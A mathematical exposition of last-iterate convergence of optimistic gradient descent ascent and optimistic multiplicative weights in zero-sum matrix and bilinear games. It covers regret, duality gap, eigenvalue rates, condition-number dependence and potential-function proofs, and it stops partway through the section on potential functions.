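# Last-iterate convergence of optimistic gradient methods in zero-sum games, and how the variance of the equilibrium sets its speed

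## Zero-sum games, optimistic updates and why the last iterate matters

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Learning theorists study how players might reach one if they start from arbitrary strategies and, after each round, shift a little towards whatever would have done better. Under the simplest rules of this kind, the average of all the strategies played approaches an equilibrium, but the strategies themselves circle it or drift away. Optimistic gradient methods change these rules slightly so that the current strategies converge too. This is called last-iterate convergence, where an iterate is the pair of strategies at a given step.

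The speed of that convergence differs greatly between games, and three variances explain a good part of the difference. Payoff variance measures how much the payoffs of a player's actions differ under the current strategies. Equilibrium variance measures the spread of an action drawn at random from an equilibrium strategy. Noise variance at equilibrium measures the error in the players' payoff estimates when both play the equilibrium.

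### The game, its equilibrium and the distance to it

In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player pays the second one unit; if they differ, the second pays the first. A payoff matrix A records what the first player pays, with that player's actions as rows:

A = [ 1, −1 ; −1, 1 ]

Anyone who always shows the same side soon loses, so the players randomise. Write p for the first player's vector of probabilities and q for the second's. The expected payment is p'Aq, where the prime marks a transpose. The first player wants it small and the second wants it large, so the problem is

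min over p, max over q of p'Aq.

If arbitrary vectors x and y replace the probabilities, this becomes the bilinear saddle-point problem, min over x, max over y of x'Ay. "Bilinear" means linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. A zero-sum matrix game is the case in which x and y are probability vectors. These vectors form the simplex, whose boundary consists of the strategies that give some action probability zero. With two actions, the probability of the first one determines the whole strategy, so p and q can also stand for the two players' probabilities of choosing their first action. The expected payment in matching pennies is then (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

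A Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (p*, q*) with

p*'Aq ≤ p*'Aq* ≤ p'Aq* for every p and q.

The middle term is the value of the game. In matching pennies the only equilibrium is p* = q* = 1/2, with value zero. This equilibrium is interior, meaning that every action has positive probability. All of a player's actions must then earn the same payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, since otherwise the player would move probability to the better ones. So when the second player plays q*, the first player has no incentive to keep p at 1/2. The first player's gradient is the payoff vector Aq, which does not depend on p. Each player reacts only to the other, which is why simple learning rules cycle.

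To say how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium one needs a measure, and the choice turns out to matter. The duality gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by best responding:

DG(p, q) = max over v of p'Av − min over u of u'Aq.

The duality gap is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, it equals |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. If the first player shows heads three times in four and the second half the time, the gap is 0.5.

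The other two measures compare the strategies themselves. Total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities played and those of the equilibrium, added over both players. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is

KL(p*, p) = Σᵢ p*(i) log( p*(i) / p(i) ),

again added over the two players. It grows without limit if a player nearly abandons an action that the equilibrium uses. In matching pennies with a fair opponent, KL is about 0.14 at p = 0.75, about 1.6 at p = 0.99 and about 6.2 when tails has a chance of one in a million. The duality gap hardly moves between the last two cases, from 0.98 to almost 1.

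Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, set out the relation between the three. With a_max the largest absolute entry of A,

DG² / (2a_max)² ≤ TV² ≤ KL.

To prove the first inequality, let u be the best response to q, v the best response to p, and c the value of the game. The gap is then p'Av − u'Aq. Because (p*, q*) is an equilibrium, p*'Av is at most c and u'Aq* is at least c, so the gap is at most (p − p*)'Av + u'A(q* − q). No entry of Av or A'u exceeds a_max in absolute value, so the gap is at most a_max times the summed absolute differences between the entries of (p, q) and (p*, q*), which is 2a_max·TV. The second inequality is Pinsker's, which bounds twice the squared TV of each player by that player's KL.

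A small KL guarantees a small gap, but one can infer little about KL or TV from a small gap without knowing the game. For example, in matching pennies with payoffs 1 and 0.998 instead of 1 and −1, the equilibrium is still (1/2, 1/2) and a_max is still 1, but every pair of strategies has a gap of at most 0.002, even those as far from equilibrium as the simplex allows.

### What no-regret learning guarantees, and for what

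The classical guarantee concerns averages. A player's regret after T rounds is the difference between what the player actually got and what the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have got against the same opponent. If the players used p₁, p₂, … and q₁, q₂, …, the two regrets are

R₁ = Σₜ pₜ'Aqₜ − min over u of Σₜ u'Aqₜ,

R₂ = max over v of Σₜ pₜ'Av − Σₜ pₜ'Aqₜ.

Add them. The payments actually made appear once with each sign and cancel. What remains is max over v of Σₜ pₜ'Av, minus min over u of Σₜ u'Aqₜ. Since the payment is linear in each strategy, a sum over rounds is T times the payment at the average strategy. With p̄ and q̄ for the averages,

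R₁ + R₂ = T · DG(p̄, q̄).

The duality gap of the average strategies is the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T, so upper bounds on the regrets give an upper bound on the gap. Freund and Schapire published the result for two-player games in 1999. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove the equality for networks of such games as well.

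Any method whose regret grows more slowly than T therefore solves the game on average. The standard one is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, which multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its latest payoff:

pₜ₊₁(i) ∝ pₜ(i) exp( −η(Aqₜ)(i) ), qₜ₊₁(j) ∝ qₜ(j) exp( η(A'pₜ)(j) ).

Here ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to one, and η is the step size. With m actions, the regret of multiplicative weights is at most of order √(T log m) against any opponent, so the gap of the average falls like 1/√T. This guarantee requires a step size tuned to T, as Cheung points out in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, though summaries tend to omit the condition. For a fixed η, the usual analysis bounds the regret per round by 2η plus a term that vanishes as T grows, so the bound levels off instead of going to zero.

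None of this constrains the strategies played in any particular round. Suppose that in matching pennies the players take turns switching to whichever side beats the opponent's current one. Starting from heads–heads, the first player switches to tails and the second follows, then the first returns to heads and the second follows, which completes the cycle. After each full cycle, both averages are exactly 1/2, both regrets are zero and the gap of the average is zero. Yet in every round one of the players could have gained two units by switching, so the gap of the pair being played is 2, the largest possible.

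### Plain gradient play moves outwards

Gradient methods with small steps avoid such jumps but not the circling. The simplest case has no probabilities in it. Let x and y be single numbers and f(x, y) = xy, with the first player choosing x to make f small and the second choosing y to make it large. The only saddle point is (0, 0). In gradient descent ascent each player steps along the current gradient:

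xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ.

Square both and add. The cross terms cancel, and

xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²).

Every step multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 + η²), so the path spirals outward from any starting point other than the solution. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by half a percent per step, or by a factor of about 145 over a thousand steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but cannot stop it, because the factor exceeds one for every positive η. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proves the same divergence for vectors, where f is the inner product of x and y.

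In the same run, the average iterate approaches the solution as T grows if η = 1/√T, the usual choice. Since yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = ηxₜ, the average of the x values over T steps is the total change in y divided by ηT. With this η, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of at most √e, about 1.65, over the T steps, so the average of x is at most about 2.65/√T times the starting distance. The last iterate still ends about 65 percent further from the solution than it started, however long the run.

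Multiplicative weights has a similar problem inside the simplex. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, show that in a game with an interior equilibrium, the KL divergence from equilibrium never decreases at any step, so play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, even if the step size shrinks over time. Cheung proves that if the players don't start at equilibrium and the step size is constant and small enough, then for any threshold there is a time after which at least one action always has probability below it, though which action can change. In a two-player game with a unique interior equilibrium and a small step size η, at least two of the probabilities fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover infinitely often.

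The discrete steps cause the drift but not the circling. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) find that when a broad family of such rules is run in continuous time on zero-sum games, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, so play neither converges nor escapes. Each finite step adds a small error to this motion, and the calculation for xy shows that these errors all point outward. To stop the drift, a method has to add an inward push at least as large.

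### The optimistic correction

Optimistic gradient descent ascent, OGDA, supplies that push by replacing the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the bilinear problem:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2ηAyₜ + ηAyₜ₋₁,

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 2ηA'xₜ − ηA'xₜ₋₁.

The OGDA step for x is the plain gradient step −ηAyₜ plus a correction −ηA(yₜ − yₜ₋₁). The correction assumes that the gradient will change over the next step by as much as it changed over the last, so each player responds to the opponent's predicted next move. On f(x, y) = xy, the change yₜ − yₜ₋₁ is roughly ηxₜ, so the correction to x is roughly −η²xₜ, which pulls x straight towards zero. The correction to y pulls it towards zero in the same way. Plain gradient play increases the squared distance to the equilibrium by a fraction η² per step, while the corrections reduce it by about 2η². For small steps, the squared distance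 therefore shrinks by a fraction of about η² per step, and OGDA converges exponentially on this problem.

Daskalakis and colleagues explain the name "optimistic" in terms of regret. A player who knew the next gradient in advance could add it to the record of past ones and would then have only constant regret over the whole game. The player can't know the next gradient, but an opponent who also moves in small steps will not have changed much since the last round, so the last gradient is a good forecast. The method is optimistic because it assumes the opponent is predictable. That assumption may fail against an adversary, but in self-play both sides use the same steady rule.

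If x and y are probability vectors, the steps may lead out of the simplex, and the method needs a projection Π back to the nearest permitted point. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, traces the method in this form to a 1980 paper by L. D. Popov that later authors largely overlooked. Write z for the pair (x, y) and G(z) for the pair (Ay, −A'x). Popov's version keeps a second sequence w, at which the players evaluate their gradients:

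gₜ = G(wₜ), zₜ₊₁ = Π(zₜ − ηgₜ), wₜ₊₁ = Π(zₜ₊₁ − ηgₜ).

Without constraints, Π is the identity, and eliminating z gives wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − 2ηgₜ + ηgₜ₋₁, the rule above. Popov proved that the iterates converge to a saddle point for any fixed η below 1/(3L), where L bounds how fast the gradient changes.

The extragradient method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, is closely related to OGDA but computes two new gradients per step. It takes a trial step, evaluates the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and takes the actual step with the new gradient. OGDA gets nearly the same effect with one new gradient per step by reusing the previous one. This helps players in an actual game, who would have to play an extra round to get an extra gradient.

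Optimistic multiplicative weights, OMWU, applies the same correction to the logarithms of the probabilities:

pₜ₊₁(i) ∝ pₜ(i) exp( −η(2Aqₜ − Aqₜ₋₁)(i) ),

qₜ₊₁(j) ∝ qₜ(j) exp( η(2A'pₜ − A'pₜ₋₁)(j) ).

Suppose that in matching pennies the first player plays heads with probability 1/2, and the second player has just raised their probability of heads from 0.55 to 0.60. With step size η = 0.1, plain multiplicative weights would lower the first player's probability of heads to 0.490. OMWU lowers it to 0.485 because it responds to the increase in the second player's probability as well as its current value. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, gives an equivalent form in which each player weights each action by the exponential of that action's total past payoff, with the most recent round counted twice.

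No projection is needed here, because a positive probability multiplied by an exponential stays positive. But a rare action changes slowly in absolute terms, however strongly the payoffs favour it. Orabona notes that OGDA slows down only near a saddle point, whereas OMWU may slow down just because it is near the boundary. This is one reason proofs for OMWU came later and needed more assumptions. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that OMWU's last iterate converges in zero-sum games, assuming the equilibrium is unique. Orabona removed that assumption in June 2026 and extended the result from bilinear games to smooth functions that are convex in x and concave in y.

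### Who needs the last iterate

Whether last-iterate convergence matters depends on how the strategies will be used. Cai and colleagues give the reason closest to game theory, which is that the last iterate describes what the players actually do each day. If two firms or two bidding programs learn against each other, their average behaviour over a year may be an equilibrium even though neither played anything like it on any day. A forecast of tomorrow's play based on that average would be wrong, and the players incur losses from what they actually play each day. Bailey and Piliouras use this point to criticise the common description of multiplicative weights as "converging to equilibrium".

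The last iterate also matters for training neural networks. Daskalakis and colleagues wanted to train generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and a second tries to distinguish it from real data. This is a zero-sum game in the weights of the two networks. But a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and the loss is not convex in one player's weights and concave in the other's. The derivation above used linearity to replace a sum over rounds with T times the value at the average. Without linearity, it no longer shows that the average weights are close to an equilibrium, and the averaged network may perform worse than every network that went into it.

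One can avoid averaging weights by keeping all the past networks and choosing one at random for each use. This is sound because it averages the networks' behaviour rather than their weights, but it takes a lot of storage. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for language models in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. Human preferences can be cyclic across a population, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, so there may be no best answer to train towards. Nash learning from human feedback instead sets up a zero-sum game and looks for a model whose answers no rival beats more than half the time. Averaging over training would mean storing and serving a long series of large models. Chen and colleagues also explain why OMWU suits this use better than OGDA. OMWU adjusts the logarithms of the probabilities, which a language model already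 computes up to a constant, whereas OGDA would need a projection onto the simplex of all possible answers.

There are also many cases where the average works well. Someone who has the matrix of a poker endgame and wants its solution can run any no-regret method, average the iterates, and keep only the average. The average can converge quickly, too. If both players use OMWU with a suitable constant step, the sum of their regrets stays below 2(log m + log n) + 1 for payoffs between −1 and 1, a bound that Tsuchiya attributes to Rakhlin and Sridharan. With ten actions each, this is about 10.2 for any number of rounds, so after a thousand rounds the gap of the average is at most about 0.01. No comparable bound holds for OMWU's last iterate.

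Cai and colleagues note that one can turn an average into a last iterate by running any no-regret method for T − 1 steps and then playing the average at step T. The final pair is near equilibrium, although everything before it may have been cycling. They therefore require "any-time" guarantees, which must hold at every step and not only at one fixed in advance, and they construct a method that meets this standard by having the players play running averages throughout. So wanting good final strategies is not enough reason to use OGDA or OMWU in a matrix game. The case for them is much stronger where averaging is impossible or where the ordinary learning path itself is of interest. The last iterate can also converge faster. Each early round keeps a weight of 1/T in the average, so in general the average's error cannot fall faster than about 1/T, while the last iterate's error may fall exponentially.

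### Two meanings of "fast"

That last possibility needs care because two kinds of rate are easy to confuse. Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, and hence exponentially in the number of steps. If the factor may depend on the payoff matrix, the rate is instance-dependent. Lazarsfeld and colleagues, among others, call such rates "universal", which suggests the opposite to an outsider. A uniform rate is a bound that depends only on T and the numbers of actions, and holds for all games of a given size whose payoffs lie in a fixed range.

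Suppose a method's error after T steps is exp(−δT), where δ > 0 depends on the game. The error vanishes exponentially in every game. But for any T, there are games with δ so small that the error is still close to one, so the method has no uniform rate. This is how OMWU can converge linearly in each game with a unique equilibrium and yet be arbitrarily slow across games.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues is a typical instance-dependent result. It covers preference games that have an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. After an initial period whose length also depends on the game, OMWU's KL divergence falls like exp(−k·η²ε³C²·t), where k is a constant, ε is the smallest equilibrium probability and C measures how strongly the payoffs respond when play is away from equilibrium. If ε drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the guaranteed exponent shrinks a thousandfold.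 Convergence is still exponential, but it may not be visible in a run of ten thousand steps.

OGDA's last iterate converges linearly in each matrix game, at a speed that depends on the game. Cai and colleagues cite proofs that its duality gap also falls at a uniform rate of 1/√T, the best possible for this method. Between the last iterate and the average is the best iterate, the pair with the smallest error among steps 1 to T. A bound on the best iterate shows only that play came close to equilibrium at some point. Someone who knows the matrix can compute the gap at each step and keep the best pair, but a player who sees only their own payoffs can't tell which step it was.

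## Exact calculation in games without constraints

If x and y can be any vectors, OGDA needs no projection, and each step is the same linear function of the last two pairs of strategies. We can then calculate the speed of convergence exactly from an eigenvalue of this function, instead of bounding it, and see what the speed depends on.

### Splitting the game into directions

Every real matrix A has a singular value decomposition. For each singular value σ ≥ 0 there are unit vectors u and v with Av = σu and A'u = σv, and the vectors for different singular values are orthogonal. If the second player moves one unit along v, the first player's gradient changes only along u, by σ, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The game therefore splits into separate games, each involving only two numbers, a = u'x and b = v'y, with payoff σab.

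Within one of these small games, OGDA becomes

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ − s(2bₜ − bₜ₋₁), bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + s(2aₜ − aₜ₋₁), where s = ησ.

The step size and the strength of the payoffs enter only through their product s. Now combine the two numbers into one complex number, w = a − ib, whose absolute value is the distance to the saddle point at zero. The two equations become

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2is)wₜ + is·wₜ₋₁.

A sequence of the form wₜ = λᵗ solves this if

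λ² − (1 − 2is)λ − is = 0.

Under the square root in the quadratic formula stands (1 − 2is)² + 4is. The imaginary parts cancel and leave 1 − 4s², so

λ = ½(1 − 2is ± √(1 − 4s²)).

For s up to 1/2 the square root is real. Write r for it. The larger root then has squared absolute value ¼(1 + r)² + s², and since r² = 1 − 4s², this simplifies to

|λ|² = (1 + √(1 − 4s²))/2.

That is below one for every s between 0 and 1/2, so the distance shrinks exponentially. The other root has a minus sign in place of the plus. When s is small, this root is close to zero, so its contribution, which comes from the arbitrary choice of a "previous" pair at the start, disappears within a few steps.

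### How large a step is too large

When s > 1/2, the square root is imaginary and the larger root satisfies |λ|² = 2s² + s√(4s² − 1). This reaches one at s = 1/√3, about 0.577, where λ lies on the unit circle at an angle of 60 degrees and the players repeat a six-step cycle forever. For larger s they spiral outward. OGDA therefore converges from every starting point if s is below 1/√3 in every direction, which means η < 1/(√3·σ_max), where σ_max is the largest singular value.

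Anagnostides and Penna (2020), in *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games*, derived this quadratic and the exact threshold for square invertible matrices. They used the Z-transform, a control theory tool for analyzing a linear recursion through the roots of a polynomial. Popov's 1980 condition, η < 1/(3L), allows s up to 1/3 here, a little over half of the true range.

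The best s for a single direction is 1/2, which multiplies the distance by 0.707 at each step. Convergence is much slower at s = 0.57, where the factor is 0.981, and at s = 0.6 the distance grows by almost 6 percent per step.

Anagnostides and Penna also point out that OGDA converges just as well with a negative step size, even though both players then move in the direction that hurts them. Only s² matters for the speed, and reversing the sign of η amounts to replacing A with −A, which leaves the saddle points unchanged when there are no constraints. This need not hold in a game played with probabilities, since an action that is best under A may be worst under −A.

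### A worked example beside plain gradient play

Take matching pennies with payoffs of ±1 and η = 0.1. The matrix has singular values 2 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction that raises both of a player's probabilities together, which the players can't use because their probabilities sum to one. That leaves σ = 2 and s = 0.2. As long as no probability reaches 0 or 1, the projection does nothing and the formula applies:

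√(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.917, |λ|² ≈ 0.958, |λ| ≈ 0.979.

The distance to equilibrium falls by about 2.1 percent per step, or tenfold in 108 steps. If the players start at p = 0.75 and q = 0.5 with no earlier movement, they are about 0.026 from (1/2, 1/2) after 108 steps. They still circle the equilibrium as they approach it, turning about 12 degrees per step, so they complete a turn about every 30 steps and roughly halve their distance with each turn.

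From the same starting point, plain gradient play multiplies the squared distance by 1 + s² = 1.04 at each step and reaches the edge of the simplex within forty steps.

In the proximal point method, each player steps along the gradient at the pair of strategies where the two are about to land. Players could not use this method in an actual game because each would need to know the other's next move. It gives |λ|² = 1/(1 + s²), the reciprocal of the squared factor for plain gradient play. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (2019) treats OGDA and the extragradient method as approximations of the proximal point method and derives exponential rates for both from that view. In a single direction, the approximations are close when s is small. Up to smaller terms, the squared factor is 1 − s² − s⁴ for OGDA and 1 − s² + s⁴ for the extragradient and proximal point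 methods. At s = 0.2, the per-step factor is 0.979 for OGDA and 0.981 for the other two.

All of these inward pulls are proportional to s², so halving the step size quadruples the number of steps, although each step is only half as long. The pull therefore vanishes in the usual continuous-time limit, where the step size η goes to zero and each step counts as time η. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis, 2023) shows that plain gradient play, OGDA and extragradient all lead to the same differential equation in this limit, and that its solutions circle forever on the simplest bilinear games. The equations differ when the next-order terms in the step size are kept. On bilinear games, solutions of the OGDA equation then converge and those of the plain gradient play equation diverge, as the discrete methods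 do.

### From a neighbourhood to the exact rate

The exact rate took several papers to reach. Popov had proved convergence without a rate. In 2017 Daskalakis and colleagues proved something weaker in one respect but with explicit numbers. They scaled A so that σ_max ≤ 1 and followed the quantity Δₜ = |A'xₜ|² + |Ayₜ|², which is zero exactly at the saddle points. For small η they showed

Δₜ ≤ (1 − η²σ_min⁴)Δₜ₋₁ + 16η³Δ₀,

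where σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value. The first term shrinks Δ at every step, but the second adds a fixed amount back. The bound therefore levels off at 16ηΔ₀/σ_min⁴, which puts the last iterate in a neighbourhood of the saddle points whose size depends on η.

For f(x, y) = xy with η = 0.01, that neighbourhood has a radius of 40 percent of the starting distance. Guaranteeing a radius of 1 percent would require η ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ and more than 300 billion steps. By the exact formula, OGDA with η = 0.4 comes within 1 percent of the starting distance in fewer than 50 steps. The leftover term came from the method of proof, since the iterates converge to the saddle point.

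Liang and Stokes (2018), in *Interaction Matters*, removed it for square matrices of full rank. They factored the two-step recursion into a pair of one-step recursions, which is the quadratic formula above written with matrices, and bounded each factor by its largest singular value. With η = 1/(√8·σ_max), the last iterate comes within ε of the saddle point after

16(σ_max/σ_min)² log(4√2·R/ε)

steps, where R bounds the distance of the first two iterates from the saddle point. By their reckoning, the earlier theorem had needed a number of steps of order ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε), so the dependence on the accuracy dropped from polynomial to logarithmic.

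de Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, completed the picture for every matrix, including rectangular and singular ones. In a direction with σ = 0 the recursion is simply wₜ₊₁ = wₜ, so that part of the strategies never moves. OGDA thus converges to the saddle point nearest to the starting pair, whatever the step size and whatever "previous" pair one invents to start the recursion. This rules out wandering within a large set of equilibria. For η up to 1/(2σ_max), the long-run factor is the |λ| above with s = ησ_min, and they prove that no smaller factor holds for all starting points.

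At the step size that Liang and Stokes used, the exact factor improves only slightly on their bound. When σ_max is twice σ_min, their bound gives 147 steps per tenfold reduction and the exact factor gives 140. The two agree even more closely when σ_max/σ_min is larger. The more important improvement is that the exact calculation covers all matrices and permits longer steps.

The eigenvalue describes only long-run behavior. The eigenvectors for OGDA's two roots are not orthogonal, so the distance can grow at first, and the bound includes a constant factor to allow for this. De Montbrun and Renault found controlling this factor to be among the most delicate parts of the proof. The factor does not depend on the number of actions, but it grows without bound as s in any direction approaches 1/2, where the two roots merge. At exactly 1/2, the error behaves like t·λᵗ instead of λᵗ.

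### The slowest direction sets the pace

All directions share one step size, which is limited by the largest singular value. The direction with the smallest nonzero singular value converges slowest. If A has singular values 1 and 2 and η = 0.25, the stronger direction has s = 0.5 and a factor of 0.707, while the weaker has s = 0.25 and a factor of 0.966. By the time the error in the weaker direction has fallen tenfold, the error in the stronger one is negligible.

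The speed of convergence therefore depends on the condition number κ = σ_max/σ_min. With η = 1/(2σ_max), the slowest direction has s = 1/(2κ), and for large κ the factor is close to 1 − 1/(8κ²), so the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows with the square of κ.

One can do slightly better by pushing the strongest direction past s = 1/2, where it slows down, in order to speed up the weakest. The best step size makes the two equally fast. Anagnostides and Penna identified this balance, and de Montbrun and Renault worked out a closed formula for it. For singular values 1 and 2, the best η is about 0.280 and the factor 0.956. The number of steps that the exact factors imply for each tenfold reduction in the error is:

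| σ_max/σ_min | η = 1/(√8·σ_max) | η = 1/(2σ_max) | Best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 140 | 66 | 51 |
| 10 | 3,680 | 1,840 | 1,380 |
| 100 | 368,000 | 184,000 | 138,000 |

The simple step size 1/(2σ_max) looks more sensible than the optimal one. Careful tuning reduces the number of iterations by about a quarter, but it requires knowing σ_min. It also risks divergence on a badly conditioned matrix. For large κ, the optimal step size approaches the divergence threshold 1/(√3·σ_max), so overestimating it by a few percent crosses that threshold.

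In the best-known illustration of OGDA, Daskalakis and colleagues simulated a generator that learns the mean of a normal distribution against a linear discriminator. This is the easiest case in the table because the payoff matrix is the identity up to sign, so all its singular values are equal. Fast convergence in this example doesn't indicate how OGDA behaves when the singular values differ widely.

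Other methods have the same dependence on κ² but better constants. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, calculated the best factors for large κ when the coefficients can be tuned separately. For OGDA with simultaneous moves, the factor is about 1 − 1/(6κ²), which agrees with the last column. If the players move in turn, so that the second sees the first's new strategy, the factor improves to about 1 − 1/κ². Moving in turn also allows plain gradient play to cycle at a bounded distance, but it still does not converge.

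Extragradient's best contraction factor is 1 − 2/κ² per step, or roughly 115 steps per tenfold reduction at κ = 10, and each step requires two gradients. Reaching this rate takes a very large trial step and an actual step that shrinks toward zero. In the limit, each player performs ordinary gradient descent on |A'x|² or |Ay|². This may suit a computer that has the matrix, but two players who had to play out the trial steps would spend half their rounds far from equilibrium.

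Giving the players different step sizes does not help with conditioning. If the first player uses η_x and the second η_y, dividing x by √η_x and y by √η_y turns the recursion into the symmetric one with step size √(η_xη_y). Only the product η_xη_y matters, so one player can take steps ten times longer if the other takes steps ten times shorter. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (Hadiji and Sachs, 2026) gives the resulting condition for convergence as η_xη_yσ_max² < 1/3.

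Changing the game does remove the dependence on κ. de Montbrun and Renault keep the first player's payoffs but give the second player new ones, built from the pseudo-inverse of A, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. All nonzero directions then have the same effective strength, and the factor can be made arbitrarily close to 0.707, compared with 0.956 in the original game for singular values 1 and 2. The second player's strategy still has the same limit. The method has limited practical value, because anyone who has the pseudo-inverse can compute a saddle point directly, but it confirms that only unequal singular values slow OGDA down in this setting.

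### What changes when x and y are probabilities

Without constraints, (0, 0) is always a saddle point of x'Ay, and when A is invertible it is the only one. In a matrix game the solution may be somewhere else entirely. Suppose the first player pays

A = [ 1, 2 ; 3, 4 ].

Whatever the opponent does, the first player loses less with the first row and the second player gains more with the second column, so these two choices form the equilibrium. Unconstrained OGDA on the same matrix converges to x = y = 0, which isn't a pair of strategies.

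The calculation also applies when the equilibrium is interior and OGDA's path stays inside the simplex, as in the matching pennies example, provided A is restricted to changes in the probabilities that sum to zero. If a step would leave the simplex, the projection alters it in a way that depends on which probabilities have reached zero. The recursion is then piecewise linear, and the eigenvalues of the separate pieces do not determine the behavior of a path that moves between them.

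OMWU is not linear even in the interior. For a small step size, one plain multiplicative step changes p by approximately

−η(diag(p) − pp')Aq,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the entries of p on its diagonal. The matrix in brackets multiplies the gradient, and it changes whenever p does, so a fixed σ cannot describe such a step. Its rows are tiny for rare actions, which accounts for OMWU's slowness near the boundary.

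The same quadratic reappears only near an interior equilibrium, where p and q barely change, but with the covariance matrices of the equilibrium strategies multiplying A. Hadiji and Sachs find that the threshold of 1/3 still applies there. Their result does not bound how long OMWU takes to get close enough to the equilibrium for the linear approximation to hold.

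## Potential-function proofs for games played with probabilities

Proofs for games played with probabilities track a single number, called a potential, whereas the eigenvalue calculation followed the whole path. The potential is never negative and falls at every step. The hard part is showing that it falls by enough.

How much is enough depends on the rate one wants. If Φₜ is the potential and every step satisfies

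Φₜ₊₁ ≤ Φₜ − cΦₜ₊₁

for a fixed c > 0, then Φₜ₊₁ ≤ Φₜ/(1 + c), which is linear convergence. If the guaranteed fall is only cΦₜ₊₁², progress slows as the potential shrinks, and the bound decreases roughly like 1/(ct).

### Why OGDA's steps die out

In Popov's form of OGDA, the players use the old gradient gₜ₋₁ to step from zₜ to wₜ, the pair of strategies they play, and then use the new gradient gₜ to step from zₜ to zₜ₊₁. Popov's convergence proof, which Orabona reconstructs, tracks the distance from zₜ to an arbitrary equilibrium u = (p*, q*).

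For any pair w = (x, y),

G(w)·(w − u) = x'Aq* − p*'Ay ≥ 0,

because x'Aq* is at least the value of the game and p*'Ay is at most the value. So a gradient step from w never points away from u. The players actually step from z, and this costs an error term. But the move to wₜ has already used gₜ₋₁, so the error involves only the change gₜ − gₜ₋₁, which L bounds. The result is

‖zₜ₊₁ − u‖² + ηL‖zₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖² ≤ ‖zₜ − u‖² + ηL‖zₜ − wₜ₋₁‖² − (1 − 3ηL)‖zₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖² − (1 − ηL)‖wₜ − zₜ‖².

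The potential is the squared distance to u plus a small multiple of the latest movement. It falls whenever the players move, provided η < 1/(3L), and Popov's limit on the step size comes from this condition. Since the potential can't drop below zero, the squared movements over an infinite run have a finite sum, so the movements shrink to zero. Any pair at which OGDA stops moving is an equilibrium, because a projected gradient step from that pair returns the same pair.

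To get a rate, one needs to know how much OGDA moves when it is not at equilibrium. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*, supply such a bound. Write mₜ² for the squared movement ‖zₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖² + ‖wₜ − zₜ‖². If η ≤ 1/(8L), then for every other pair of strategies v,

mₜ ≥ 0.63·η·G(zₜ₊₁)·(zₜ₊₁ − v)/‖zₜ₊₁ − v‖.

In a matrix game, the duality gap of z is the maximum of G(z)·(z − v) over v. Any two pairs of strategies are at most 2 apart, so the gap at zₜ₊₁ is at most 3.2·mₜ/η. Since the sum of the mₜ² stays bounded, the average gap over T rounds is at most of order 1/(η√T).

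This is the mean of the individual rounds' gaps, which is much more informative about actual play than the gap of the average strategy. At most one round in ten can have a gap above ten times the bound, but nothing shown so far rules out the last round being one of them.

### A residual that never rises

If a measure of error never rises and is small at one of the first T steps, it is small at step T. So a proof for the last iterate needs a measure that never rises, or rises very little.

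Without constraints, the natural candidate for a potential function is the length of the gradient, ‖G(z)‖, which is zero exactly at the equilibria. It nearly works for the extragradient method, but each OGDA iterate depends on the previous two. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, 2020) gives a one-variable example in which the gradient at z is z itself. If the last two iterates are 0 and then δ > 0, the next is (1 − 2η)δ. When η is small, the combined length of the last two gradients jumps from δ to almost 1.41δ, even though the iterate has moved closer to the equilibrium at 0.

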